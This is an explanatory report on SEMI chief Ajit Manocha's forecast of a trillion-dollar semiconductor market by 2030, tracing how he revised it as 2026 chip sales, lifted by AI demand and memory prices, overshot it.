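# Ajit Manocha's forecast of a trillion-dollar semiconductor industry driven by AI

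## What Manocha forecast and how he revised it

Ajit Manocha is president and chief executive of SEMI, the trade association of companies that design and make chips or supply the equipment and materials for making them. In 2018 he forecast that worldwide chip sales, then a little over $400 billion a year, would pass $1 trillion before 2030, and he expected artificial intelligence to be the main driver. For the next seven years he repeated the figure to industry audiences and governments, usually as "$1 trillion by 2030". In May 2026 he told a trade show in Kuala Lumpur "I was wrong" and said that revenue would reach $1 trillion that year, as Shu (2026) reported in *SEMICON SEA 2026*.

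### Manocha, SEMI and the count of chip sales

Manocha studied chemistry in India and moved to the United States for a research post at Bell Labs. He then went into manufacturing, first at a troubled chip factory in Madrid. He later helped lead the separation of Philips Semiconductors, now NXP, from its parent company. He came out of retirement twice, first to run the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and then to lead SEMI, according to 3D InCites' *A Conversation About Leadership with SEMI CEO Ajit Manocha* (2024).

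SEMI dates from 1970, when the young industry needed common standards and safety rules for handling hazardous materials. By 2018, it also lobbied governments on what it called the "four Ts" of trade, talent, tax and technology, according to *Ajit and the History of SEMI*, McLellan's (2018) account of a press briefing. SEMI (2026) says it reaches more than 4,000 companies and 1.5 million professionals. Manocha gives keynotes at its SEMICON trade shows, held each year in several regions.

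Many of SEMI's members sell the machines, gases and silicon wafers used in fabs, the factories that make chips, so they earn money when somebody builds a new one. A forecast that the chip market will double is therefore also an argument for buying their products, and Manocha used it to ask for more fabs, more trained workers and more cooperation between governments. He was not a neutral forecaster, though his interest does not make the number wrong.

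Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, regards the forecast mainly as an act of leadership. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *The Chip Insider®–Vision is not engineering* that a good vision is a rough sketch, since details give critics something to attack. He thinks a trillion dollars was big enough to make chief executives look past the next quarter. They then had to admit to needs that no company could meet alone but that SEMI was well placed to address. Hutcheson means this as praise, but it also suggests that Manocha did not choose the figure for its precision.

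Manocha forecast worldwide annual revenue from semiconductor sales, which is separate from what equipment makers earn. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a body of chip companies, compiles the sales every month and forecasts the market twice a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' group, publishes the monthly results. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *반도체 1조달러 이후 시대 전망…세미콘 웨스트 2026 '첨단 패키징·이종집적' 방점* that cumulative sales for 2026 passed $1 trillion in August by the WSTS count.

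Other ways of measuring the industry give larger totals. The consulting firm McKinsey now estimates the 2030 market at $1.6 trillion, using a different method from the one behind its older $1 trillion forecast, as Bits&Chips' *Rethinking the chip market pushes 2030 estimate to 1.6T* explains. The older method relied on the revenue that chipmakers report and put the 2024 market at roughly $630 billion to $680 billion. Only the older figures are comparable with Manocha's forecast.

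### The trillion-dollar statements, 2018 to 2025

There is no good evidence that Manocha was the first to forecast a trillion-dollar semiconductor industry. On the opening day of SEMICON West 2018, SEMI's San Francisco show, an analyst at the association's market symposium predicted that the industry would top $1 trillion in the foreseeable future. By SEMI's own account of the event, Manocha later added a date, saying the industry could get there by 2030, "maybe sooner". SEMI was then forecasting only as far as 2020, when it expected the industry to reach $500 billion.

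He had been more cautious in March. In answer to a question at SEMICON China, he forecast strong growth in the market for chip-making equipment to 2022, which in McLellan's paraphrase was about as far ahead as anyone could predict.

Manocha's earliest dated statement of the forecast in his own name is *The Rebirth of the Semiconductor Industry*, a September 4, 2018 post published by SEMI (2018). He expected chip sales to pass half a trillion dollars in 2019 and wrote, "I predict they will surpass $1T before 2030." The post is largely about AI. He noted that internet companies were rushing to design their own chips and that venture capitalists had put more than $1.5 billion into AI chip start-ups in 2017, twice as much as the year before. He also cited an IBM estimate of a $2 trillion opportunity by 2025 in AI that supports decisions. He offered these as signs of demand and did not calculate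 his $1 trillion forecast from them.

To grow from about $400 billion in 2017 to $1 trillion in 2030, the industry would have to expand by a little over 7 percent a year, or about 8 percent to get there a year earlier. Manocha later said that it had been growing at about 8 percent a year for many years. His forecast was therefore close to the existing trend, and AI was the reason to expect that trend to continue.

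Two other reports differ slightly on the amount or the date. A SEMI write-up of a talk in Shanghai, apparently from December 2018, gives the revenue forecast as "trillions of dollars by 2030". That is probably a loose paraphrase, since Manocha kept forecasting one trillion for years afterwards. DoNews' *半导体市场规模2026年8月突破1万亿美元* (2026), a short AI-written brief in Chinese, dates his forecast to 2017, but the dated statements begin in 2018, as does the account in Manocha's own slides.

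McKinsey also forecast a trillion-dollar industry in April 2022. *The semiconductor decade* projected growth of 6 to 8 percent a year up to 2030, assuming that prices rose about 2 percent a year and that supply and demand came back into balance. An accompanying chart, *What's driving the semiconductor market*, shows sales rising from $590 billion in 2021 to $1,065 billion in 2030. In 2023, SEMI credited the forecast only to "analysts", as did 3D InCites in its profile of Manocha a few months later.

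The two forecasts had the same total but different sources of growth. McKinsey expected chips for cars to grow fastest, at 13 to 15 percent a year, and chips for computing and data storage to grow slowest, at 4 to 6 percent, according to Chang (2024), in *Here comes the US$1tril semiconductor industry, says Ajit Manocha CEO of SEMI*. Most AI chips belong to the computing and data storage category.

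Manocha usually paired the trillion-dollar figure with a call for more fabs. At SEMICON Europa in Munich in November 2023, he said that the fabs already planned would not be enough for a trillion-dollar market and that the industry needed at least 50 more, according to SEMI's *Shaping A Sustainable $1 Trillion Era* (2023). EE Times Europe's *SEMICON Europa* (2023) quotes him at the same event calling AI's potential to fuel the industry's growth "huge". In early March 2024, he opened SEMI's Industry Strategy Symposium in Vienna by again arguing that planned capacity would fall short of the goal of $1 trillion by 2030. Dahad (2024) reported this under the headline *We'll Need Many More Fabs to Meet $1 Trillion by 2030 Goal*.

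On May 28, 2024, at SEMICON Southeast Asia in Kuala Lumpur, Manocha said more of those fabs should go to Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, so that the industry would have spare capacity in case of a disaster or a pandemic. He also urged Malaysia to join the SEMI International Policy Summit, a recently launched series of meetings between chip executives and government officials. His forecast there looked further ahead than usual. He said chip sales had taken about 50 years to reach $500 billion and would double to $1 trillion "within just the next five years". He described three waves of demand: connected devices in the last decade, AI in this one and quantum computing in the next, which could bring the industry to $5 trillion by 2050. Chang thought the $5 trillion figure might be too optimistic.

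In India, Manocha said that the industry would probably reach $1 trillion in six or seven years and that India would be Asia's next semiconductor powerhouse, according to *Ajit Manocha, President and CEO of SEMI*, an undated page on the Indian government site PMIndia.

He used the three waves again in a SEMI webinar on November 20, 2024. The slides, *Analyzing AI-Driven Growth* (Manocha, Apte and Grupen-Shemansky, 2024), forecast sales of $1 trillion by 2030 and attribute about half of the market's growth until then to generative AI. They also summarize his 2018 post as a prediction that AI applications would take the industry to $1 trillion "by 2030", although he had made the bolder prediction of "before 2030" in the post.

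In January 2025, speakers at SEMI's strategy symposium discussed a larger market of about $1.3 trillion around 2030, 3D InCites reported, while Manocha's presentation dealt with the fabs the industry still needed. That October, SEMICON West met in Phoenix under the theme "The Path to $1T". LaRont (2025) wrote in *SEMICON West* that the industry expected at least $1 trillion by 2030, and that some people expected closer to $1.3 trillion. Manocha told the audience that some of his colleagues found his growth projections too conservative, but LaRont reports no new figure from him.

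### The revisions of 2026

Manocha changed the date in his forecast before he apologized. On March 2, 2026, at an electronics conference in Faridabad, India, he said that semiconductor sales had been $775 billion in 2025, would cross $1 trillion in 2026 and would exceed $2 trillion by 2035 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Global semiconductor industry likely to cross $2 trillion by 2035*). He listed lobbying governments and training workers among SEMI's priorities for the year.

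Two months later, in Kuala Lumpur, he said "I was wrong" and added SEMI's projection for 2030, which was $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion. He said some experts considered even the upper figure conservative. He still forecast more than $2 trillion for 2035. He also made much the same requests as before, urging Southeast Asian countries to work together on talent, energy and geopolitical risk.

Manocha's admission that he was "wrong" is a little harsh on his earliest forecast. In 2018 he said the industry would reach a trillion dollars "before 2030" and "maybe sooner", and 2026 fits both. The admission applies better to his later forecast, which treated 2030 as the expected date rather than the latest one.

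Over the summer, SEMI officials other than Manocha gave their own figures for chip sales in 2030. On July 22 Terry Tsao, the association's president for Taiwan, said that sales could reach $1.5 trillion, as TechNews' *SEMI：2030 年全球半導體產值有望達 1.5 兆美元* (2026) reported. Less than six weeks later, on August 31, a SEMI executive expected more than $2 trillion, at least a third higher, according to Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026).

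The next figures attributed to Manocha himself come from a September post on the trade blog AnySilicon, *AI Could Drive Semiconductor Industry Toward $2 Trillion by 2030*, which credits him with forecasting nearly $2 trillion by 2030 and possibly $3 trillion by 2035. The post is weak evidence because it doesn't identify a speech as its source and wrongly puts the industry past $1 trillion in 2025.

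Reports from SEMICON West in October conflict on Manocha's forecast for 2035. *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035* (Liu, 2026) is based on an interview with him there, but in the summary under that headline he calls $2 trillion by 2035 "entirely achievable". A Korean report of the opening day, *SEMI “반도체 1조달러 돌파, 2035년 3조달러 간다”* (이, 2026), also has $3 trillion in its headline and attributes the figure to SEMI. The DoNews brief may explain the difference, because it reports that he gave a range of $2 trillion to $3 trillion in his speech of October 13. The brief is machine-written and therefore weak evidence by itself, but a range would account for both of the other reports. He most likely treated $2 trillion as safe and $3 trillion as within reach.

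| Date and place | Speaker | Forecast of annual chip sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018, SEMI website | Manocha | Over $1 trillion before 2030 | SEMI |
| March 2024, Vienna | Manocha | $1 trillion by 2030 | Dahad |
| May 2024, Kuala Lumpur | Manocha | $1 trillion by 2030; $5 trillion by 2050 | Chang |
| November 2024, webinar | Manocha | $1 trillion by 2030 | Manocha and colleagues |
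| March 2026, Faridabad | Manocha | $1 trillion in 2026; over $2 trillion by 2035 | Chakraborty |
| May 2026, Kuala Lumpur | Manocha | $1.4–1.8 trillion by 2030; over $2 trillion by 2035 | Shu |
| July 2026 | Terry Tsao, SEMI Taiwan | $1.5 trillion by 2030 | TechNews |
| August 2026 | SEMI executive | Over $2 trillion by 2030 | Focus Taiwan |
| October 2026, San Francisco | Manocha | $2 trillion by 2035, or up to $3 trillion | Liu; DoNews |

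Some of these figures looked dated within months. At the October opening, Joe Stockunas, SEMI's president for the Americas, proposed a toast to the first trillion. He said the industry had grown almost fourfold from $400 billion, counting the forecast for the end of 2026, 이 reported. That works out to nearly $1.6 trillion, an estimate made with more than two months of the year left. If the estimate holds, 2026 sales will fall within the range Manocha gave in May for 2030 and exceed Tsao's figure of $1.5 trillion for that year.

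From the same estimate of $1.6 trillion, sales would need to grow only about 2.5 percent a year to reach $2 trillion by 2035, so they could reach that level even with a serious slump in between. Reaching $3 trillion would take about 7 percent a year, roughly the rate behind his 2018 forecast.

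## Actual chip sales compared with the forecast

In October, SEMI's Joe Stockunas expected chip sales of $1.6 trillion in 2026. On December 1, WSTS raised its estimate for the year to about $1.80 trillion and forecast about $2.60 trillion for 2027, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that reproduces WSTS's charts. If the estimate is right, sales in 2026 will be about 2.6 times what they would have been on a steady climb to $1 trillion in 2030.

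### Annual and quarterly sales, 2023 to 2026

Chip sales were already growing fast before 2026. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) puts 2024 sales at $630.5 billion, up 19.7 percent from 2023, which implies 2023 sales of about $527 billion. Sales rose another 26.2 percent to $795.6 billion in 2025, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026). Those two years of growth provided more than half of the increase needed to go from 2023 sales to $1 trillion.

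The semiconductor industry sold $702 billion worth of chips in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 and 102 percent more than in the first half of 2025, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026).

On October 5, SIA announced that chip sales for the year had passed $1 trillion by the end of August (박, *세계 반도체 매출, 1조 달러 넘어섰다…18개월 연속 성장*, 2026). It put July sales at $147.9 billion and August sales at $159.7 billion (Evertiq, *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026*, 2026). These monthly figures are three-month moving averages, so the August figure is the average of June, July and August, and adding the monthly figures gives only a rough total for the year. First-half sales plus the July and August figures come to about $1.01 trillion, which agrees with the announcement.

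Chen (2026) reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that third-quarter sales were $517.7 billion, up 24.1 percent from the second quarter. It was the first quarter in which sales exceeded $500 billion, a total that took almost all of 2023 to reach. Sales for the first nine months of 2026 were about $1.22 trillion.

WSTS compiled all of these figures from completed sales, but the full-year figure of $1.80 trillion is partly an estimate. It includes about $583 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly a third of the total and 13 percent more than third-quarter sales. If sales stayed at the third-quarter level, the year would end at about $1.74 trillion. A year earlier, also with three quarters of results in hand, WSTS estimated 2025 sales at $772 billion, which proved about 3 percent too low. An error of that size in either direction would make little difference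 to the comparison with Manocha's forecast.

The 2027 figure is much less certain because the year has not begun. EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) gives the WSTS numbers to the nearest $100 million, but that precision is not evidence that they are accurate.

| Period | Chip sales, $ billion | Growth on a year earlier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
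| 2023 | 527 | – | Measured (worked back from 2024) |
| 2024 | 630.5 | 19.7% | Measured |
| 2025 | 795.6 | 26.2% | Measured |
| First half of 2026 | 702 | 102% | Measured |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 517.7 | 147% | Measured |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | about 583 | about 144% | Implied by the WSTS estimate |
| 2026 | 1,803 | 126.6% | Two-thirds measured, one-third estimated |
| 2027 | 2,599 | 44.1% | Forecast |

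Growth is also expected to spread to more regions in 2026. In 2025 the Americas and Asia Pacific each grew by 30 percent or slightly more, while Europe grew by 6.7 percent and Japan shrank by 4.3 percent, according to the regional table in WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). EconoTimes reports that WSTS expects growth of 85 percent in Europe and 53.7 percent in Japan in 2026. The Americas are still expected to lead, with sales up 159.9 percent to $666.5 billion.

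### Why sources differ on the 2025 total

Published totals for 2025 range from about $772 billion to about $850 billion, partly because they were compiled at different times. In February 2026, SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026) used WSTS data from before the fourth quarter was final. WSTS published a higher total of $795.6 billion on March 6. More than half of the difference came from revising fourth-quarter sales from $236.6 billion to $238.9 billion. In Faridabad on March 2, Manocha put 2025 sales at $775 billion, which was closer to WSTS's December 2025 estimate than to the total SIA had already released.

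The research firm Gartner has also raised its total for 2025 chip sales, from a preliminary $793 billion in January (Gartner, 2026) to $805.3 billion by April and $809.0 billion by August.

TechInsights, the firm where Dan Hutcheson works, seems to have the largest total for 2025. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) forecast sales of $1,046.8 billion in 2026, up 26 percent, so its figure for 2025 must have been about $830 billion. The same calculation with its May forecast gives about $850 billion. WSTS compiles what the industry ships, whereas the research firms make their own estimates and probably count some companies or products differently.

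The gaps are small compared with the forecasting errors of 2026, but they make it safer to compare forecasts from different firms by growth rate than by dollar total.

### The growth rate behind $1 trillion in 2030

Manocha gave an end point and no yearly figures, so his forecast has to be turned into a path before anyone can compare it with sales in 2026. The simplest path assumes the same percentage growth every year. It can start in 2023, the year of his Munich speech. The compound annual growth rate over the seven years to 2030 is then

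(1,000 ÷ 526.8)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percent a year.

Three years of growth at that rate give the level for 2026:

526.8 × 1.096³ ≈ $693 billion.

The starting figure is sound because it follows from the WSTS total for 2024 and that year's published growth rate. If sales had grown 9.6 percent a year from that figure, they would have been lower than they actually were. Actual sales were 9 percent above this path in 2024 and 26 percent above it in 2025. The 2026 estimate of $1.8 trillion is 160 percent above it, a level the industry would not have reached until after 2036 at 9.6 percent a year.

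Starting the forecast path in a different year changes the size of the gap but does not close it. A path from about $400 billion in 2017, the last full year before Manocha's first forecast, reaches about $750 billion in 2026. Even a path from actual 2025 sales reaches only about $833 billion, less than half the current estimate.

Chip sales rise and fall in cycles, so a person who expects $1 trillion in 2030 can also expect some years well above the trend. It would therefore be unfair to treat the $693 billion as Manocha's prediction. But an ordinary boom would not have brought sales close to what WSTS now expects for 2026. Three consecutive years of growth above 20 percent last occurred in 1993–1995, according to TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026). Growth of 20 percent a year from 2023 would have brought sales to about $910 billion in 2026, roughly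 half of the WSTS forecast.

### The revised range for 2030

Manocha's May revision looks too low after only seven months. The estimate for 2026 is already at the top of SEMI's range for 2030, $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion, so sales in 2030 could be no higher than in 2026 if they are to be within that range. If the WSTS forecast for 2027 is also right, sales would have to fall by about 30 percent between 2027 and 2030. Such a fall is possible because the industry has deep slumps, but Manocha was predicting growth.

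The range looked low even when Manocha gave it. In April, Gartner (2026) had forecast $1.32 trillion for 2026 and $1.55 trillion for 2027. On May 21, TechInsights' *CPL Biweekly Update* (2026) put 2026 sales at close to $1.42 trillion, already above the bottom of SEMI's range for 2030. SEMI probably started from a 2026 total of about $1 trillion, the figure Manocha used in the same speech. From that outdated total, reasonable growth of 9 to 16 percent a year would give $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion in 2030.

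Manocha's forecast of $2 trillion in sales for 2035 also looks too low. WSTS now expects sales to pass that level in 2027, eight years earlier.

### Whether other forecasters did better

WSTS's forecasts should have been hard to improve on, because many of the market researchers who prepare them work for the companies whose sales they are predicting. WSTS says the researchers, who come from its member companies, pool their knowledge at meetings each May and November.

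In August 2025, *Global Semiconductor Market show continued growth in Q2 2025* (2025), from the industry's statistics organization, WSTS, forecast 2026 sales of $800 billion, up 9.9 percent from 2025. That is almost exactly the annual growth needed to get from the 2023 level to Manocha's $1 trillion in 2030.

WSTS raised its figure for 2026 to $975 billion in December 2025 and to $1.51 trillion in June 2026. The second increase, $536 billion, was larger than the whole chip market in 2023. In August 2026 the figure rose to $1.655 trillion, but WSTS stressed that this was not a new forecast, since it had only replaced its second-quarter projection with actual results and kept its growth assumptions for later quarters. The $800 billion figure from August 2025 came from the same kind of update. The December 2026 estimate is the fifth WSTS figure for the year in 16 months, and each has been higher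 than the one before.

The research firms also kept raising their forecasts. In August, Gartner (2026) increased its forecast for 2026 sales to $1,555 billion, almost exactly what it had forecast in April for 2027. TechInsights raised its growth forecast from 26 percent in January to 67 percent in May.

| Published | Forecaster | Forecast for 2026, $ billion | Forecast growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
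| August 2025 | WSTS (update) | 800 | 9.9% |
| December 2025 | WSTS | 975 | 26.3% |
| February 2026 | TechInsights | 1,047 | 26% |
| April 2026 | Gartner | 1,320 | 64% |
| May 2026 | TechInsights | about 1,420 | 67% |
| June 2026 | WSTS | 1,511 | 89.9% |
| August 2026 | WSTS (update) | 1,655 | 108% |
| August 2026 | Gartner | 1,555 | 92% |
| December 2026 | WSTS | 1,803 | 126.6% |

The accuracy of these forecasts depends on whether they are judged on the direction of sales, the year sales would reach a trillion dollars, or the size of the market. All the forecasters expected growth, as Manocha had since 2018. This was easy to predict because the market had usually grown over the long run. TechInsights calculated average growth of 10.1 percent a year from 1979 to 2026, using its own forecast for 2026.

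A few forecasters named the right year for the first trillion before Manocha did on March 2. TechInsights announced in January that sales would pass $1 trillion in 2026, about four years earlier than most forecasts had said, and explained that the older forecasts had assumed steady growth and normal cycles. SIA said in February that the industry was on track for the same milestone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry on track to hit $1 trillion in sales in 2026*. The WSTS forecast from December was within 3 percent of $1 trillion but still below it. None of these forecasts was made far in advance, and the year was much easier to predict in January 2026 than it would have been in 2018.

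Until the spring, all the forecasts of the market's size were far too low. The current estimate for 2026 is 85 percent higher than the December 2025 forecast. TechInsights correctly predicted the year sales would reach a trillion dollars, but in January it expected them to grow only 69 percent from 2024 to 2029. It expected most of that growth in 2025 and 2026 and less than 3 percent a year afterward, so it apparently saw the first trillion as the peak of a boom.

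Manocha's original forecast is harder to grade on size because he gave a threshold, which sales of $1.01 trillion would have passed just as sales of $1.8 trillion do. If his later forecast meant the size of the market in 2030, sales would have to fall about 45 percent from the 2026 estimate for it to come true.

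## How much of the growth came from AI and from memory prices

Manocha expected AI to account for about half of the chip market's growth up to 2030. AI was the main cause of the surge in 2026, but most of the extra revenue came from higher prices for memory chips, which he does not seem to have foreseen.

### The claim about AI's share of growth

At SEMICON West in July 2024, Manocha said that AI, the second of his three waves of demand, would drive 52 percent of semiconductor growth by 2030 (LaRont, 2024, *SEMICON WEST 2024 Kicks Off in San Francisco*). He also named vehicles, smart manufacturing and medical technology as strong markets. In an interview that November with the automation company Festo, he said, "AI will be the driver of semiconductor growth in the future."

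The one-half share in his webinar slides from the same month refers to generative AI, which is narrower than AI as a whole. Manocha and colleagues list SEMI and McKinsey as the sources but do not define what the share includes. It could cover only AI processors, every chip in an AI data center, or those chips plus the ones that run AI in phones and laptops.

McKinsey's publications do not give AI's share of the growth. McKinsey's *Generative AI* estimates how much computing the technology will need in 2030, about 25 × 10³⁰ operations in the base scenario, rather than its share of chip revenue. McKinsey's *Computing to propel chip boom* forecasts that computing and data storage will provide 55 percent of growth from 2024 to 2030, or $460 billion, but that category also includes ordinary PCs and servers. McKinsey's older trillion-dollar forecast attributed 70 percent of growth to cars, computing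 and wireless devices together, according to Lim's *Auto, wireless and computing to lead semiconductor charge towards US$1 trillion mark*.

### Which chips grew in 2026

WSTS sorts chips by type, not by use, so its figures don't list AI separately. Most AI processors count as logic chips, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them counts as memory. The table combines 2025 sales from WSTS with the December estimate for 2026, as IT之家 reported it.

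| Type of chip | 2025, $ billion | 2026 estimate, $ billion | Growth | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230.0 | 1,023 | 345% | 79% |
| Logic | 299.5 | 464.5 | 55% | 16% |
| All others | 266.1 | 316 | 19% | 5% |
| Total | 795.6 | 1,803 | 127% | 100% |

Memory's share of the increase is the rise in memory sales divided by the rise in all chip sales:

(1,023 − 230) ÷ (1,803 − 796) ≈ 0.79.

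Memory and logic each grew by 39 percent in 2025. Logic was the larger category, so it accounted for about half of the increase, compared with roughly two-fifths for memory. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, contributed more than a third of the industry's growth, according to Gartner figures in The National CIO Review's *Semiconductor Market Revalued as AI Drives Significant Growth*. Growth that year was therefore much closer to the usual picture of an AI boom, in which companies buy large numbers of AI processors.

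The memory boom explains why the 2026 total is so large, but the industry would probably have passed Manocha's $1 trillion threshold without it in 2026 or 2027, still well before 2030. If memory sales had stayed at $230 billion, the WSTS estimates for all other chips would still bring the total to about $1.01 trillion. The same calculation with Gartner's lower August figures gives $938 billion.

Connected devices, the first of Manocha's waves, added little. In June, WSTS expected sales of sensors and optoelectronic chips to grow by about 3 percent in 2026 and analog chips by 10 percent. Claus Aasholm of the research firm Semiconductor Business Intelligence calculates that data centers now account for just over 51 percent of chip revenue. Sales for all other uses, including phones, PCs, cars and industrial equipment, remain below their last peak, according to Evertiq's *The semiconductor industry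 as it is, not as it is told* (2026). In May, Manocha still listed connected devices and quantum computing alongside AI as sources of rapid growth, Shu reported. Neither WSTS nor Gartner names quantum computing as a cause of growth in 2026.

### How AI demand raised memory prices

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Its makers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM that pass data over a very wide connection. As companies build AI data centers, they buy more HBM.

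Memory makers produce HBM on the same kind of silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM, but HBM needs more wafer area for the same amount of storage. Switching wafers to HBM leaves fewer for the DRAM in phones, PCs and ordinary servers. New fabs take years to build and equip, so total supply cannot rise quickly. Buyers compete for the remaining ordinary DRAM, and they all pay more for it, including companies that have nothing to do with AI.

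HBM accounts for only a small part of memory sales. The research firm Yole expected HBM revenue to double to $34 billion in 2025, according to DQIndia's *Artificial intelligence (AI) as semiconductor growth engine*. If it tripled in 2026, it would add about $68 billion, less than a tenth of the increase in memory sales, so most of the increase must have come from ordinary memory.

The switch to HBM is also only part of the explanation. HBM contains no NAND, the type of memory used for long-term storage, yet Gartner expects NAND revenue to rise by 372 percent in 2026, compared with 247 percent for DRAM. AI data centers have added to demand for NAND directly because they need a lot of fast storage to keep their processors supplied with data.

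Low investment made both shortages worse. Aasholm says memory makers had held back spending for years because prices were poor and the price of NAND had collapsed. Micron, one of the largest makers, has since moved about a third of its phone and PC capacity to data center products. With more spare capacity, the same AI demand would have raised prices less.

In April, Gartner forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 125 percent in 2026 and NAND prices by 234 percent, while memory revenue would grow from $216.3 billion to $633.3 billion, or 193 percent. Even if all memory prices rose by only 125 percent, price rather than volume would explain roughly 65 percent of the revenue growth. The share must be higher because Gartner expected NAND prices to rise more.

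A closer estimate depends on how sales divide between the two types. Gartner's August growth rates imply that DRAM made up about 73 percent of memory revenue in 2025 and NAND about 27 percent. With unchanged volumes, the price increases would have multiplied memory revenue by

0.73 × 2.25 + 0.27 × 3.34 ≈ 2.54.

Gartner expected memory revenue to reach 2.93 times its 2025 level. By this estimate, volume would rise by only about 15 percent, and higher prices would account for about 80 percent of the growth. If prices account for the same share of memory growth in the December WSTS estimate, higher memory prices would account for roughly three-fifths of the growth in all chip sales in 2026.

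That may be too low. Between April and August, Gartner raised its memory forecast for the year by $204 billion and said the pricing cycle had been stronger than it anticipated. Memory makers could not have added much capacity in those four months.

Yole Group forecasts that chip revenue will nearly quadruple by 2031 while the industry ships barely more silicon than today (Chen, 2026, *Chip revenue heads to US$2.4 trillion on price, not volume, Yole says*). Before the price surge, the firm's *$1 Trillion by 2030* had already found that generative AI was not significantly increasing the number of wafers the industry used.

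### AI as a cause and AI as a share of sales

Gartner estimates that AI data centers will account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue in 2026, or about $568 billion, and more than 53 percent by 2030. In April, it estimated the share of "AI semiconductors", which may be a narrower category, at about 30 percent. Aasholm's figure of 51 percent is higher because it covers all data centers.

AI may still have caused most of the growth, because its effect is the difference between actual sales and what sales would have been without it. Suppose a phone maker pays twice as much as last year for the same DRAM because data centers have bought up the supply. The whole payment counts as revenue from phones, but AI caused half of it. Gartner's 36.5 percent leaves out all such payments.

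Some smaller effects reduce AI's contribution to the growth. Gartner expects high memory prices to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028, so AI is also reducing some sales of chips for phones and PCs. Part of the growth would have happened without AI, since the market had been expanding for decades.

Manocha's "half" lies between the narrow count and the broad one. EMSNow's *Powering AI* projects that revenue from chips in AI data centers will grow 56.3 percent a year from 2025, to more than $1.2 trillion by 2028, which implies about $315 billion in 2025. Gartner's figure for 2026 is $568 billion. The increase of about $250 billion is a third of the $746 billion by which Gartner expected the whole market to grow. This fraction is approximate because the two sources may define an AI data center differently. Adding the higher prices that AI demand imposed on other buyers would probably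 raise AI's contribution to well over half.

Manocha's claim was far too low in dollar terms. Chip sales had to grow by about $370 billion from their 2024 level to reach $1 trillion, and half of that is $185 billion. AI data centers are estimated to add more than that in 2026 alone.

WSTS also attributes the surge in memory to AI. In June it listed AI infrastructure and HBM among the main sources of growth, and in December it said the increase in its forecast came mainly from memory demand from AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026).

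### Whether the boom will last

Growth that comes from prices can reverse quickly, as it often has in memory. Memory sales fell by about a third in 2019 and by nearly 30 percent in 2023. Rebounds can be just as sharp. After the 2023 slump, WSTS (2024) forecast growth of 76.8 percent for the following year. If memory sales fell by a third from the 2026 estimate, the industry would lose about $340 billion in annual sales, more than the entire memory market in 2025.

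Manocha believes the industry could be moving from boom and bust to a longer period of expansion, according to the poorly sourced September post on AnySilicon. The post says AI creates demand for many kinds of chips at once, so the industry depends less on any single consumer product. He was already optimistic before the memory boom. TechHQ's *Semiconductor nationalism is not necessarily a bad thing, says SEMI CEO*, apparently from about 2023, summarizes an interview in which he predicted very few, shallow downturns.

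In *Today's chip boom won't last* (van Gerven, 2026), Malcolm Penn, an analyst at the research firm Future Horizons, predicts a downturn, "maybe this year, if not, next." He points out that AI chips bring in between a quarter and half of the industry's revenue but make up less than 1 percent of the chips it ships, and that total shipments are weak. He expects average prices to collapse when data center building slows, and the memory market to crash once new capacity opens.

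Penn also argues that the more optimistic forecasts are unrealistic because they would require chip sales to rise from 0.6 percent of world GDP to 1.5 percent by 2035. With world GDP at roughly $120 trillion, the WSTS estimate would already put chip sales at about 1.5 percent. Penn could still be right that sales cannot stay that high, but his recent record gives little reason for confidence. In January he forecast growth of 12 to 18 percent for 2026, according to DQIndia's *Global semiconductor industry could grow 12% (18%) in 2026*.

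History gives his argument more support. At SEMI's strategy symposium in January, some older audience members worried about a slump in late 2026 or 2027, and Dan Hutcheson reminded them of the crashes of 1975, 1985 and 2001. Hutcheson (2026) recalls in *The Chip Insider* that in 1985 memory makers had built five times as many DRAM fabs as they needed, most of which opened that year. He also credits Manocha with first naming 2026 as the trillion-dollar year. If Hutcheson is right, Manocha had revised his date by January, well before his speech in Faridabad, and was among the earliest forecasters to get the year right.

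Handel Jones, chief executive of the consulting firm IBS, warned of a possible downturn in 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *Semicon China 2026*. SEMI's own analysts still describe the industry in terms of cycles. They see signs of a slowdown in wafer shipments, though not necessarily an imminent one, and say the next test is whether customers absorb chipmakers' accumulated inventory.

There is a strong case that growth will continue in 2027. Gartner expects memory to remain in short supply even as new capacity opens. EconoTimes reported that WSTS expects both memory and logic sales to grow by about half that year, memory to more than $1.5 trillion and logic to nearly $700 billion.

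Customers are also committing to purchases further ahead than usual. Aasholm says purchase commitments by the largest buyers have risen from about $250 billion to $600 billion within a few quarters, and he considers the change structural. One Micron customer has signed a five-year supply contract, longer than the industry's usual cycle of about four years. Stacy Rasgon, who has covered chip companies for 18 years at the investment firm Bernstein, thinks this may be the first real "supercycle" of his career, according to firesidealpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*. Gary Dickerson, chief executive of Applied Materials, calls it "the best time in industry history" in Digital Today's *Applied Materials CEO says semiconductor boom has no end in sight*. His company sells chip-making equipment, so he has a commercial interest in persuading customers to keep building.

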